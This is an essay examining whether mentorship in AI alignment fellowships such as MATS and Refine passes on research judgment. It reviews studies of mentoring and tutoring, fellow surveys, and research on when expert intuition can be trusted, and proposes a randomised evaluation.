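A related study, Wang and Shibayama's *Mentorship and creativity*, suggests that what a supervisor passes on may not show at first. It compared the creativity of 143 professors with that of their 685 PhD students. Students of more creative professors were not measurably more creative than others during the PhD, but they were afterwards.

If the professors had simply been giving their students creative projects, the difference should have been largest during the PhD. The delay suggests that students had learned something they could only use once they picked their own projects. But creative professors may also attract creative students, who can't show it until they graduate.

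*Development of originality under inbreeding* reports that, in a sample of mid-career life scientists in Japan, originality and the working practices that go with it tended to pass from PhD supervisors to their students. The practices carried over more strongly among people who had stayed at the university where they trained, which the paper calls inbreeding. This could be because people learn more from longer contact, or because universities keep those who already work the way their supervisors do.

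How long someone stays with a first topic also matters. The University of Tokyo's *A research paper from Prof. Sotaro Shibayama's group published* describes a survey of 270 mid-career life scientists whose publications the researchers traced for 15 years after the PhD. Those who had spent a moderate time on their first topic produced more novel work than those who had spent very little or a great deal. Exploring topics by trial and error before settling on one also helped, and the benefit lasted for more than ten years after people moved on to other topics.

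This is some of the best evidence that practice in choosing a problem improves later work on different problems. But it depends on people's memories of how they spent their time many years ago, and the more imaginative people may have explored more because they had more ideas.

### The two-sigma tutoring result

Wentworth also cites *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984) in favour of one-to-one teaching. In it, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that the average pupil with a personal tutor did better than 98% of pupils in an ordinary class, a difference of two standard deviations, or two sigma.

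The figure came from experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students, in which schoolchildren learned probability or cartography for about three weeks. The tutored children also took regular tests and reviewed what they got wrong. Another group had the same tests and review in a class of about 30 and did about one standard deviation better than the ordinary class, so about half of the effect did not require a tutor.

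Later reviews found much smaller effects. *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring* (VanLehn, 2011) put the benefit of a human tutor at 0.79 standard deviations. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) combined 96 randomised experiments and found an average benefit of 0.37 standard deviations. At that size, the average tutored pupil would do better than about 64% of untutored pupils, far below 98%, though this is still one of the larger effects in education research.

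Mentoring seems to have modest effects too. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites a review of 166 studies in which the correlation between having a mentor and academic success was 0.19. If half of the students had mentors, this would be a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between students with and without one. Many of those mentors probably gave general support rather than research supervision. In studies that didn't assign mentors at random, keener students may also have been more likely to find one.

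Even if Bloom's figure had held up, it would be weak evidence about research judgment, because a research mentor who rejects a project has no known right answer to check the decision against. The tutor in Bloom's experiments knew the right answer to every probability problem, could tell within a minute what a child had misunderstood, and prepared the child for a test on the same material.

The tutoring results are more relevant to other parts of a fellow's education. A mentor who explains how a classifier can pick up on the wrong feature is teaching something with a right answer, much as a tutor does. Tutoring studies suggest that a fellow would learn this somewhat faster from a mentor than in a class, but not that she would get better at judging which classifier is worth building.

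### What could have passed on in each study

A study that records who got a job can't separate research judgment from the other benefits of having a mentor. If a junior researcher gets a good research job two years after her fellowship, her judgment may have improved, so that she now chooses better problems. She may also have become good at training classifiers, or had her mentor's well-known name on her paper. Her mentor might have recommended her to a friend who was hiring, or paid for experiments that nobody else could afford.

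| Study | Outcome | What could explain it apart from judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerman | Nobel Prize | Selection, technique, reputation, contacts, resources |
| Malmgren and colleagues | Students trained | Selection, contacts, the mentor's time |
| Ma and colleagues | Prizes, academy membership | Selection by taste, technique, the mentor's later fame, contacts |
| Waldinger | Publications, professorship, citations | Technique, reputation, contacts |
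| Liénard and colleagues | Staying in research, people trained | Selection, two sets of techniques and contacts |
| Wang and Shibayama | Creativity after the PhD | Selection, technique |

Waldinger's study is the best evidence that good researchers give their students something of lasting value, but it doesn't show what. Resources are unlikely to be the answer, since the libraries stayed where they were. The professor's reputation probably explains part of the effect on careers, because a letter from a famous professor helps a student get a job. It is a less convincing explanation for the effect on citations decades later, when few readers would remember who supervised the author.

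Ma and colleagues and Wang and Shibayama found effects that appear later in students' careers, which point more specifically to judgment. Technique, money and a supervisor's help with papers should be most useful during the PhD and just after it, while problem choice should matter more once people run their own research. Both results fit that pattern, but they could also arise if students with good taste looked for mentors who had it.

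Waldinger's records might help to separate technique from judgment. The students in them worked on their dissertations for about three years, so most of those who finished in 1934 had chosen their subject before the dismissals, while those who finished in 1938 chose afterwards. If the professors mainly helped by steering students towards good problems, the later group should have chosen worse ones. To test this, mathematicians today could rate both groups' research questions without seeing the proofs or the names, and a researcher could then compare the ratings for Göttingen's students with those for Munich's.

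## Evidence from alignment fellowships and apprenticeships

The people who run alignment programs can interview and test their fellows, which is no longer possible with Göttingen's students. So far they have mostly asked how useful the program was and where alumni work now. John Wentworth, who began with a single apprentice, has given the most candid account of a mentor trying to teach research judgment.

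### Wentworth's apprentice

In 2021, Aysajan, who taught at a Canadian business school and had a PhD in operations research, asked on LessWrong whether anyone wanted an apprentice. Wentworth had been planning to look for one and took him on. He explains in *The Apprentice Experiment* that he hoped to produce people who can make progress on problems nobody yet knows how to approach, including alignment.

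He thought such people need many skills at once, which makes them very hard to recruit but not so hard to train. If three skills are unrelated and one person in ten has any given one, a recruiter has to test about 1,000 people to find someone with all three, but teaching all three takes only about three times as long as teaching one.

Wentworth wanted to select as lightly as possible, because an obviously exceptional apprentice might have done well with any teacher, and he would have learned little about whether he could repeat the result. He planned to check applicants for basic technical skill and a compatible personality, then pick one at random. He gave up the random draw when he saw Aysajan's post. He thought Aysajan's résumé was typical enough, but worried a little that few people have the nerve to post such a request. The PhD seems a bigger concern, because even complete success with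 someone who already had years of research training would not have shown that the method works on beginners.

Wentworth did not decide in advance what outcome to measure, because he expected success to be obvious and thought a proxy would miss what he cared about. This approach works only if the effect is huge. Most people would improve somewhat after months of hard exercises even without a mentor, so an observer could not tell how much of a modest improvement was due to Wentworth.

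Aysajan was to spend the first few months mostly on problems outside alignment, which Wentworth considered a difficult area to practise in. In one early exercise, he looked for systems other than probabilities that satisfy the assumptions behind a derivation of Bayes' rule. The two also spent a few days on writing, and discussed how to model a change in India's farm subsidies, a problem from Aysajan's research. Later, he would choose ten to twenty hard problems that would determine his projects.

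Wentworth wrote in a September 2022 comment that he didn't think the practice loop he had wanted on hard problems ever properly got going. He partly blamed the freedom he had given Aysajan over what to work on, so he later thought he should have assigned problems first. He also wished he had taught Aysajan to use prototypical examples before teaching technical material, but he had noticed only late that Aysajan lacked the skill.

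The comment lists changes to Wentworth's method but does not describe how Aysajan's research changed. The experiment should not count against apprenticeship, since the repeated practice meant to pass on illegible skills hardly took place. It is better evidence about the order of teaching, because a beginner who has to find his own hard problem can spend months searching and get little practice at solving anything. Collins, Brown and Newman had also recommended, in the 1980s, teaching problem choice last.

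One reader replied by describing two apprentices he had taken on in another field. He had selected the first more strictly, and that apprentice became world-class and now runs a successful start-up. The second looked promising, but the business they were working in closed before the apprentice could get good. If only successes like the first became widely known, apprenticeship would look more reliable than it is.

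### Teams of three

In summer 2022, Wentworth mentored a group of MATS fellows and used the program to test his ideas about training researchers. He had already tried about half the exercises with Aysajan and designed many of the others around skills Aysajan had turned out to lack.

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth gives other reasons for the teams. He argues that only about three people can work actively on the same thing in the same place, because in a larger group somebody usually ends up watching. He also thinks few people are good at even two of theory, experiment and writing, so each team had one person for each. The writer also acted as a facilitator, who asks for examples and repeats an idea back until both people have the same picture of it, without adding new ideas. A junior researcher can therefore get some of the benefit of paraphrasing her mentor from a teammate who knows no more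 than she does.

Wentworth later came to think that about three people working full-time in one room stay more focused. He based this on his experience with Aysajan and these teams, but he did not measure focus. The fellows also differed from Aysajan in many ways besides having teammates. They had applied to a competitive program and worked on alignment with a deadline.

Wentworth also changed how he taught problem choice. Aysajan had read lists of unsolved problems and looked for ones he liked. At MATS, a group of about 15 wrote out what Wentworth calls the game tree of alignment, which covers strategies for aligning AI, how each one fails, how to patch it, how the patch fails, and so on. They were supposed to notice which obstacles kept coming back. Wentworth believes that most newcomers spend years on problems of little value, and that he and two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott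 Garrabrant, reached nearly the same central problem by different routes. He hopes the exercise helps people reach that problem sooner.

Many participants found the document unmanageable. Even if it had worked perfectly, the result would have been hard to interpret, because fellows who ended up at Wentworth's problem could have found it by themselves in the tree or known where their mentor expected them to arrive.

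Two other exercises differed in how much they depended on Wentworth. In one, fellows estimated how long a computer program would take to run, then ran it to see how far off they were. In the other, they designed quick experiments. Wentworth wanted experiments that answer more than one question, by giving researchers a view of the system in which they might notice things they had not thought to ask about. Whether a design does this is a matter of tactical taste, and the exercise depended heavily on his telling each group how well it had done. He considered this a flaw and wanted to make the exercise work without him, but did not yet know how.

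The training lasted three weeks. Wentworth estimated that producing researchers with skills like his own would take closer to a year, including much more technical study and practice on problems that everyone else had failed to solve. He had spent at least a month on each of several such problems, including finding a fast method for factoring large numbers. Similar practice never became established with Aysajan, and three weeks was too short for it at MATS, so neither attempt tested the training that Wentworth believes in most. He also said he had no idea whether the workshops give people lasting skills, though people reported getting a lot from doing each one once.

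### What fellows say they gained

MATS has surveyed many more people, in less detail. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a cohort of 63 fellows who worked with their mentors for ten weeks. Fellows rated themselves from 1 to 10 at the start and again at the end, without seeing their earlier answers, and 56 completed the final survey. Their mentors rated them once, halfway through.

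| Ability | Average change in fellows' self-rating | Average mentor rating at halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the major alignment agendas | +1.93 | 6.9 |
| Technical skill | +1.53 | 7.4 |
| Research taste | +1.35 | 7.2 |
| Theory of change | +1.25 | 7.0 |

On the research taste scale, a 5 meant that a fellow could tell when she was stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and an 8 meant that she could usually find and pursue good directions independently. The average gain was a little less than half the gap between those scores, which would be a lot for ten weeks if it were real.

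MATS asked how well fellows could "independently iterate on research direction", giving examples such as noticing confusion and correcting course. A fellow who had become better at dropping failed experiments could truthfully rate herself higher without having learned anything about which question to start with. The question about theory of change is closer to problem choice because it covered whether fellows had a good account of how AI might go wrong and why their own research would help. That rating rose the least of the four, though the differences between the ratings are small and each had its own scale.

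Self-ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. Fellows who have given up ten weeks for a program would probably like to think they improved. But someone who watches an expert for the first time may realise how much she lacks and rate herself lower, which Rocket and colleagues suggest is one reason some ratings fell. The mentors gave only one rating, so their scores cannot show whether anyone improved.

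Mentorship was the most valuable part of the program for 38% of fellows, or roughly 23 of the 61 who answered, while 15 did not call any part the most valuable. Half of those who did not choose mentorship, about 19 people, chose the other fellows, so mentors came first by only a narrow margin. Fellows' experiences with mentors varied a great deal. One wrote that they would have done far less valuable research without their mentor's advice on directions, whereas another met a remote mentor for 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end and mostly gave updates.

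Alumni looking back after a year or two reversed this ranking, placing peers above mentorship. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. These percentages are higher than the 38% partly because they combine two answers.

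Some alumni's accounts closely matched the apprenticeship claim. One said the best part was quickly absorbing how experienced researchers see the world, mostly from mentors but also from other experienced people. Another credited osmosis from seminars, peers, other mentors and conversations at parties, and found it hard to say who had contributed what. Alumni whose mentors had little time or little mentoring experience generally got less from them. This modestly supports the view that mentors teach something, because their time should have made less difference if they mattered mainly for their names and contacts. But mentors may give more time to fellows who are already doing well.

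The low response rate matters more for the career figures. Of those who answered, 78% were working on alignment, whether in a job, in an internship or independently. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were, to 90%, if all of them were.

### Newer figures from four programs

MATS has grown a lot since those surveys. In its call for the summer 2026 program, it reported a total of 446 fellows and said that about 80% of alumni were working directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded a start-up in the field. Fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations in total.

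MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. An unsigned analysis of MATS data gives outcomes for 106 of them. About 64% had published something since the program, and about a third had a paper at a leading conference. The rates were much lower for the two most recent groups, who had less time to publish.

The same survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them.

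| How MATS helped | Alumni who named it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

The analysis concludes that connections and credentials are the main benefits, although skill ranks first in its own count. Both readings have some merit, because a résumé, connections and a reference are three answers that describe the same kind of benefit, while skill is only one. The skill answer also doesn't distinguish alumni who meant judgment from those who meant, say, learning to train models faster.

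The Anthropic Fellows Program, in which Anthropic's researchers mentor fellows for four months, has grown quickly. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time. A higher share of the first cohort, more than 80%, produced a paper, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, but that program was planned for only 10 to 15 people and lasted six months.

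Astra is a five-month fellowship at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* says that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. It gives no such figure for later cohorts.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, so it can take many more people. It offered over 130 three-month projects for spring 2026. Its organisers have given examples of success but no rates. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, Baron and Covarrubias, 2025) mentions papers at two leading machine learning conferences and job offers for participants. With so many projects, a few such successes would be likely even if mentoring added nothing.

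It is also unclear how many alumni stay in the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, leaves retention after one, two and three years to future research.

### Why good outcomes are hard to credit to mentors

All four programs choose people who were likely to do well anyway. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023–24. For summer 2026, it had about 2,200 applicants and made offers to about 120 of them, or roughly 5%. In 2023–24, 40% of the fellows it accepted had a perfect score on a programming test, compared with 15% of the applicants who took the test.

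Some programs select for taste. Constellation invited people with "strong strategic taste" to apply to Astra's new strategy and governance stream. If those fellows choose excellent problems in 2028, the best explanation may be that they were already doing so in 2026.

Many fellows would have worked on alignment without the program. When Rocket and colleagues asked what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24% said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. For these fellows, a job in the field two years later is weaker evidence of the program's influence than it is for the 21% who would have been at an ordinary technology company.

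Jobs and papers are also poor measures of how well someone chooses problems. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor. If the junior researcher from the monitoring example published a paper from such a project, it would show that she can investigate a question an experienced researcher thought of. If Anthropic then hired her, it would show that the company valued her work, but she might work on its questions for years without choosing one herself.

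MATS's regular evaluations also omit problem choice. Mentors in recent cohorts rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to its mission. Adding a rating for problem choice might not help much, because mentors who like a fellow seem to rate everything about the fellow highly. MATS (2026) found that a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the differences in the four ratings.

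ARENA, a five-week course in machine learning for AI safety, judges itself by similar outcomes. For its autumn 2025 course, it assessed the quality of participants, their skills, their integration into the field and their progress towards a job. These goals are reasonable for a technical course, but the same list would be harder to defend for a program that claims to develop research taste.

The measure closest to problem choice comes from MATS. Halfway through the winter 2023–24 program, each fellow wrote a research plan, which MATS alumni graded out of 100. Sixty points were for explaining which risk the research addresses and how it would reduce that risk. The median plan scored 76. But each fellow wrote only one plan, on a project that their mentor had often helped to shape, so the grade reflects the mentor's judgment as well as the fellow's. If fellows had also written a plan before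 meeting their mentor and another on a new topic a year later, MATS could have begun to measure whether their own judgment improved.

### Comparing fellows with applicants who just missed out

A better study would start with the people MATS turns away. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has written that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers. He has also written that an independent analysis of the program would be better than an internal one.

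MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026. Researchers could compare them with the 63 fellows who came closest to missing out. The two groups may well be similar, since applications only weakly predict who will do well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application data could explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts.

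But mentors also interview applicants and may notice something that later matters. A lottery would remove this worry. Each mentor could name two applicants for the last place without ranking them, and MATS could toss a coin to choose between them. The two applicants would be no worse off on average than they are now, since one of them already has to miss out.

MATS uses one sharp cutoff, but comparing applicants just above and just below it would not show the effect of mentorship. In 2026, the 600 or so applicants with the highest scores for research skill, technical ability and soft skills could apply to individual mentors. Mentors almost never chose anyone from the bottom of this group, so applicants on both sides of the cutoff almost always went without a mentor.

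The study would need to measure taste before the program begins, and MATS has a possible test. In 2026, 393 applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an applicant whom at least one mentor wanted had a 63% chance of outscoring one whom no mentor wanted, compared with 50% by chance. The general application score did about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, so the test picks up something that the rest of the application misses, though nobody has yet shown that this is research taste.

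Applicants can also misuse AI tools on the test. MATS caught 24 who did, and their average score was 64.2, the same as that of the best honest group. Participants in a study would therefore have to take the test under supervision.

Eighteen months later, everyone in both groups would spend a day writing a proposal for their next project, explaining why they chose it and which alternatives they rejected. Reviewers would then compare the proposals in pairs, without knowing who wrote them or who had been a fellow. The study should also include people who have left the field, and pay them to take part, because otherwise it would compare all the fellows with only the most determined of the others.

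Reviewers' disagreements would make this expensive. In the study by Baig and colleagues, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time before discussion. If one proposal in each pair really is better and reviewers make mistakes independently, 53% agreement means that each reviewer picks the better one about 62% of the time, and a majority of nine reviewers would be right about 78% of the time. If the 53% was just chance, no number of reviewers would be enough. The organisers should therefore test the panel on old proposals with known results before they spend money on the rest.

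One cohort would probably be too small. With 63 people in each group, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The average benefit in the school tutoring experiments was smaller, at 0.37 standard deviations. Detecting a benefit of that size would take about 115 people in each group, or two cohorts, and more if the ratings are noisy.

Some of the people who missed out on MATS would find a mentor at Astra, SPAR or a university. The comparison would then measure what MATS adds over the next best option, which would be useful to funders but would understate the effect of mentorship. Organisers could ask both groups how many hours they spent with an experienced researcher and what they worked on together.

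Fellows also get much more than a mentor. The summer 2026 program included a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager, and the alumni valued their peers at least as highly as their mentors. To separate the mentor's effect from the rest, MATS could give a third group everything except the mentor. If that seems too harsh, it could randomly assign some fellows two hours a week with their mentor and others four. Mentor time already varied this much in winter 2023–24, with a median of two hours a week and an average of three, but it wasn't assigned at random.

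The study should ask for two proposals, one in the mentor's area and one in an area where neither the mentor nor the fellow has worked. A fellow who spent three months on monitoring will know which monitoring projects other people have tried, and that alone should make her proposal there better. If she also writes the better proposal on how to test whether a model hides its abilities, for example, she has learned something she can use without her mentor. Shibayama's surveys of Japanese scientists suggest that this would depend on whether she had practised choosing problems herself, so the organisers should also record who picked her project at MATS.

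## What happens when the mentor's judgment is wrong or copied too closely

If the proposed study of MATS fellows finds that they choose problems just as their mentors would, the program will have passed on research taste very well. That would be bad news if the mentors' taste was poor. A fellow who copies a bad judgment about a dataset loses a week, but one who copies a bad judgment about which risks matter could lose years, and so could the people she later mentors.

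### When to trust an expert's hunch

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when people should trust a professional's intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually think of one workable plan without comparing options. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors in judgment, including his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

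Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that expert intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably go with what happens later, and the expert must have long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues. In one study they describe, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit noticed that infants were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but interviewers who took them through specific cases found the signs they were using, some of which were new to the medical literature. The nurses' tacit knowledge was sound because they had seen many infants and soon learned which ones were ill.

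Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite a large study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Neither condition depends on how confident the expert feels. Confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, and a few pieces of weak evidence can fit together perfectly. The junior researcher would therefore learn little by asking the mentor how sure he is about the flattery benchmark. She would learn more by asking how many benchmarks he has judged before and how he found out whether he was right.

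### What a mentor has had the chance to learn

Tactical taste largely meets both conditions. A mentor who has trained classifiers for five years has seen many results that looked too good, and he usually learned within days what was wrong with them, but only if somebody checked. If nobody had rerun the monitor without the written reasoning, its drop from 80% to 55% could have gone into a paper, and he would have learned from good reviews that such checks are unnecessary. His habits can also go out of date, because cues he learned on older models may mislead him about newer ones.

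Judging whether a project will make future AI safer is much harder to learn. The outcome depends on systems that nobody has built yet, so a mentor may see it too late to learn from it, or never see it. Even a mentor who did see the outcome would struggle to tell whether the project affected it. AI development may also be too irregular for anyone to learn which early projects make later systems safer.

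Problem choice involves both kinds of judgment, and some in between.

| What the mentor says | When he finds out if he was right |
|---|---|
| "Something else caused this drop." | Hours or days |
| "Two people can finish this in four months." | Months |
| "Other researchers will use this." | A year or more |
| "This will make future AI safer." | Many years, or never |

The junior researcher can therefore trust the mentor more on some parts of a decision than on others. The mentor has often seen a classifier learn the wrong thing, which was his fear about the lie detector, but he has watched only a few benchmarks long enough to know whether they changed anyone's plans.

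Kahneman and Klein call this mixture fractionated expertise and think most professions have it. Auditors can be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Financial analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, which makes them confident, but the feedback on their long-term judgments is late, sparse and ambiguous. The same could easily happen to a research mentor. If he is right about a mentee's bugs every week for three months, she will probably trust his view of which risks will matter in ten years, and he may trust it too, for the same reason.

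Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients he had picked out.

A mentor can similarly mistake the effects of his own influence for evidence that his judgment was right. Suppose he decides that a topic is important and assigns it to five fellows. They publish papers, cite one another and organise a workshop, and two years later the topic is popular. He takes this as a sign that he chose well, though the topic is popular mainly because he assigned five people to work on it.

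### Evidence that arrives sooner

Kahneman and Klein's conditions may be too strict a test, since some evidence about an agenda arrives long before anyone builds very powerful AI. A mentor can see whether other researchers adopt a method. A mentor who predicted that models would learn to recognise when someone is testing them can check whether they have. If an agenda depends on such predictions and they keep failing, the mentor has a reason to drop it.

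This evidence is useful but weak, because people may adopt a method only because it is easy or improves a product. Predictions are better evidence because a mentor can write them down and score them, but telling someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing takes about 150 yes-or-no predictions, even if we accept a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. A researcher who makes one tactical prediction each working day would have enough in under a year, while one who makes ten predictions a year about the direction of AI would need 15 years.

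Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), suggests asking whether an expert would know if they were wrong. He is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work. He also asks this about each subject separately. He would defer to a Cambridge mathematics professor about mathematical facts, but not about how best to teach undergraduates, since the professor has probably not tried enough other methods.

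Nanda's change of mind shows that a research agenda can get feedback within a few years. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said he had once hoped interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models but now saw it as one useful tool among many. By then, his team had found that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity detected harmful prompts better than more sophisticated methods. A junior researcher who had adopted his earlier hope without learning his reasons for it could not have worked out what such a result meant for her own project.

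Written arguments about future AI can't be settled yet either, but strangers can check them one step at a time. A reader of an essay on why monitoring matters might agree that companies will shorten their models' reasoning but doubt that sabotage would ever have shown up in it. If the mentor offers only a hunch, people can judge it only by his record, and on this kind of question he hardly has one. His inability to explain himself is therefore a bigger problem when he talks about future AI than when he suspects a bug.

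### Five judges or one

If researchers make different mistakes, one person's poor judgment does less damage. Suppose five researchers independently judge whether an agenda is worth pursuing, and each is right 60% of the time. The chance is 34.6% that exactly three are right (10 × 0.6³ × 0.4²), 25.9% that exactly four are, and 7.8% that all five are, so the majority is right about 68% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the majority is right only when the fifth is, which is 60% of the time.

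The loss of eight percentage points is for a majority vote, but researchers do not choose agendas that way. A field that pursues several agendas can succeed even if only one of them is right, and copying lowers the chance that at least one is right by much more.

| How the five reach their views | Majority right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|
| All judge independently | 68% | 99% |
| Two share a view, three judge independently | 65% | 97% |
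| Three share a view, two judge independently | 60% | 94% |
| All five share a view | 60% | 60% |

Copying looks bad here partly because all five are equally good judges. If a mentor is right 75% of the time and five junior researchers are each right 55% of the time, the juniors' independent majority is right only 59% of the time, so they would do better to copy the mentor if they had to make one decision together. But if they could pursue different agendas and judged independently, at least one of them would be right 98% of the time, compared with 75% if they all copied the mentor.

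The calculation also assumes that each person does better than chance. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of their independent judgments is right 32% of the time, less often than any one of them alone. Nobody knows whether alignment researchers are right more than half the time when they judge what will matter for future AI. At least they do not all agree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition than the interviewer had expected to standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI.

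People can also lose their independence without deciding to copy anyone. Nanda gives an example in which he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob doubts Alice's judgment, but he sees that two people believe in the project and joins them. Charlie then sees three believers, although only Alice ever assessed the project. To avoid this, Nanda tries to separate what he would conclude from his own understanding and what he believes after considering other people's opinions. The junior researcher could do the same and tell her mentor what she would conclude on her own. If she tells him a view that already takes his into account, he may mistake his own opinion for independent support.

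An imitation of someone's judgment can sometimes be more accurate than the original. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test scores. Goldberg built a simple formula to imitate each clinician, and the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. Unlike a person, a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. A junior researcher who turns her mentor's verdicts into written rules might likewise remove the effects of his mood and fatigue. But her rules would keep his consistent mistakes, and neither of them could tell which rules were wrong without known outcomes to check them against, like the patients' actual diagnoses in Goldberg's study.

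### Learning the reasons or adopting the conclusion

Learning from a mentor and deferring to one can look the same for months. Suppose two fellows with the same mentor both say that monitoring is worth working on. The first can explain that monitors are cheap to run, that they can catch sabotage before it does harm, and that they depend on the model's written reasoning staying informative. The second believes it because their mentor does. If a new type of model writes hardly any reasoning, the first fellow can see that the case for her project is weaker, while the second has to ask the mentor.

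Nanda had heard that he needed an "inside view", by which he means a clear argument from reasonable beliefs to a conclusion, without relying on who else holds it. He found this so stressful that he almost gave up on joining the field. He formed his views gradually, by doing three internships and asking the researchers he met why their work mattered. His standard questions include how exactly someone's research reduces the risk from AI, where they disagree most with other researchers, and why they aren't working on some other problem.

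He also tries to find the claims that, if false, would make a researcher switch topics. Sometimes there are none, because the researcher chose the topic for enjoyment or personal fit. A fellow who doesn't ask why her mentor chose his topic could easily copy a choice that made sense only for him. Her mentor may work on monitoring because he is unusually good at running large experiments, while she is better at theory.

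Nanda does not think everyone needs to reach their own view on everything. He defers a lot when making big decisions, and he thinks a research assistant or engineer can do excellent work on an agenda chosen by someone they trust. He is also unconvinced that thinking for himself brings him closer to the truth than averaging the opinions of several smart people. He points out that even detailed views contain some deference. Someone may understand exactly how a trained model could end up with the wrong goal and still take it on trust that this kind of training will produce powerful AI.

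He cares more about understanding the reasons because research involves many small decisions that a borrowed conclusion doesn't settle. If the second fellow knows only that monitoring is important, she can't tell whether a monitor that misses slow, subtle sabotage is a minor flaw or the main result.

Nanda even makes a case for copying one person completely. In his example, ten good researchers all believe different things. A newcomer should give each a 10% chance of being right, but she will get much more research done if she picks one at random, fully adopts that person's view and works on their agenda. She has a 90% chance of picking the wrong agenda, but dividing her effort among all ten would probably get her nowhere.

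This is good advice for one person, but its effect on a field depends on how newcomers choose. Suppose ten newcomers each pick one of ten researchers, exactly one of whom is right. If they pick independently at random, the chance that at least one newcomer picks the right researcher is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they coordinate and pick ten different researchers, the chance is 100%. If they all pick the most famous researcher, who is no more likely to be right than the others, the chance is 10%.

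When MATS chose mentors in 2023, it aimed for a variety of research agendas, so that some would be useful even if others failed. Its 15 mentors represented about a dozen agendas. Fellows in one stream could therefore copy their mentor closely without the whole cohort making the same mistake, at least where the agendas rested on different assumptions.

### Refine

In 2022, Adam Shimi tried to train people who would not follow existing mentors at all. He ran Refine, a three-month paid program at Conjecture, an AI company in London. It was for conceptual research, which tries, mostly through argument, to work out what alignment requires. Shimi looked for resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking and wanted them to develop agendas radically different from the established ones.

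He knew that independence has a drawback. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, which explains the thinking behind the program, points out that newcomers get most of their feedback by asking other researchers, but usually don't know any. Someone who avoids mentors to protect her own ideas also loses the people most likely to notice that the ideas don't work.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi judges that none of the five participants reached the program's target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, though not radically different ones, and a third was still developing an agenda. The fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. All five said they would highly recommend the program, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand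 the problem deeply.

Shimi blamed the design of the program. He had advertised on sites and chat groups that people interested in alignment already read, so he had little chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He thought he should have given more weight to whether applicants generate their own ideas and can cope with working alone. He had also spent much of the program discussing two of his own ideas and giving feedback. He would instead have started with an overview of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in theories of alignment. Participants would probably have produced better work sooner, but they might also have ended up closer to the established agendas.

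Five people are too few to show that the approach can't work. If each participant had a 20% chance of inventing a radically new agenda, which would be an excellent rate, a group of five would still produce none about a third of the time. Three months is also very short. Ma and colleagues found that successful scientists tended to move away from their mentors' topics, but they measured this over whole careers.

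Shimi came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because he decided it leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He had his own ideas about how to answer that question, so he stopped running the program and went back to research. A new agenda can also be as wrong as the mentor's. It raises the chance that someone in the field is right, but only if its inventor has some judgment.

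### What MATS mentors select for

Mentors affect which judgments spread through a field partly by choosing whom to teach. Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that the field should give more status to people who start organisations and training programs. In the comments, Kidd and a critic who hires for Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, disagreed about what MATS selects for.

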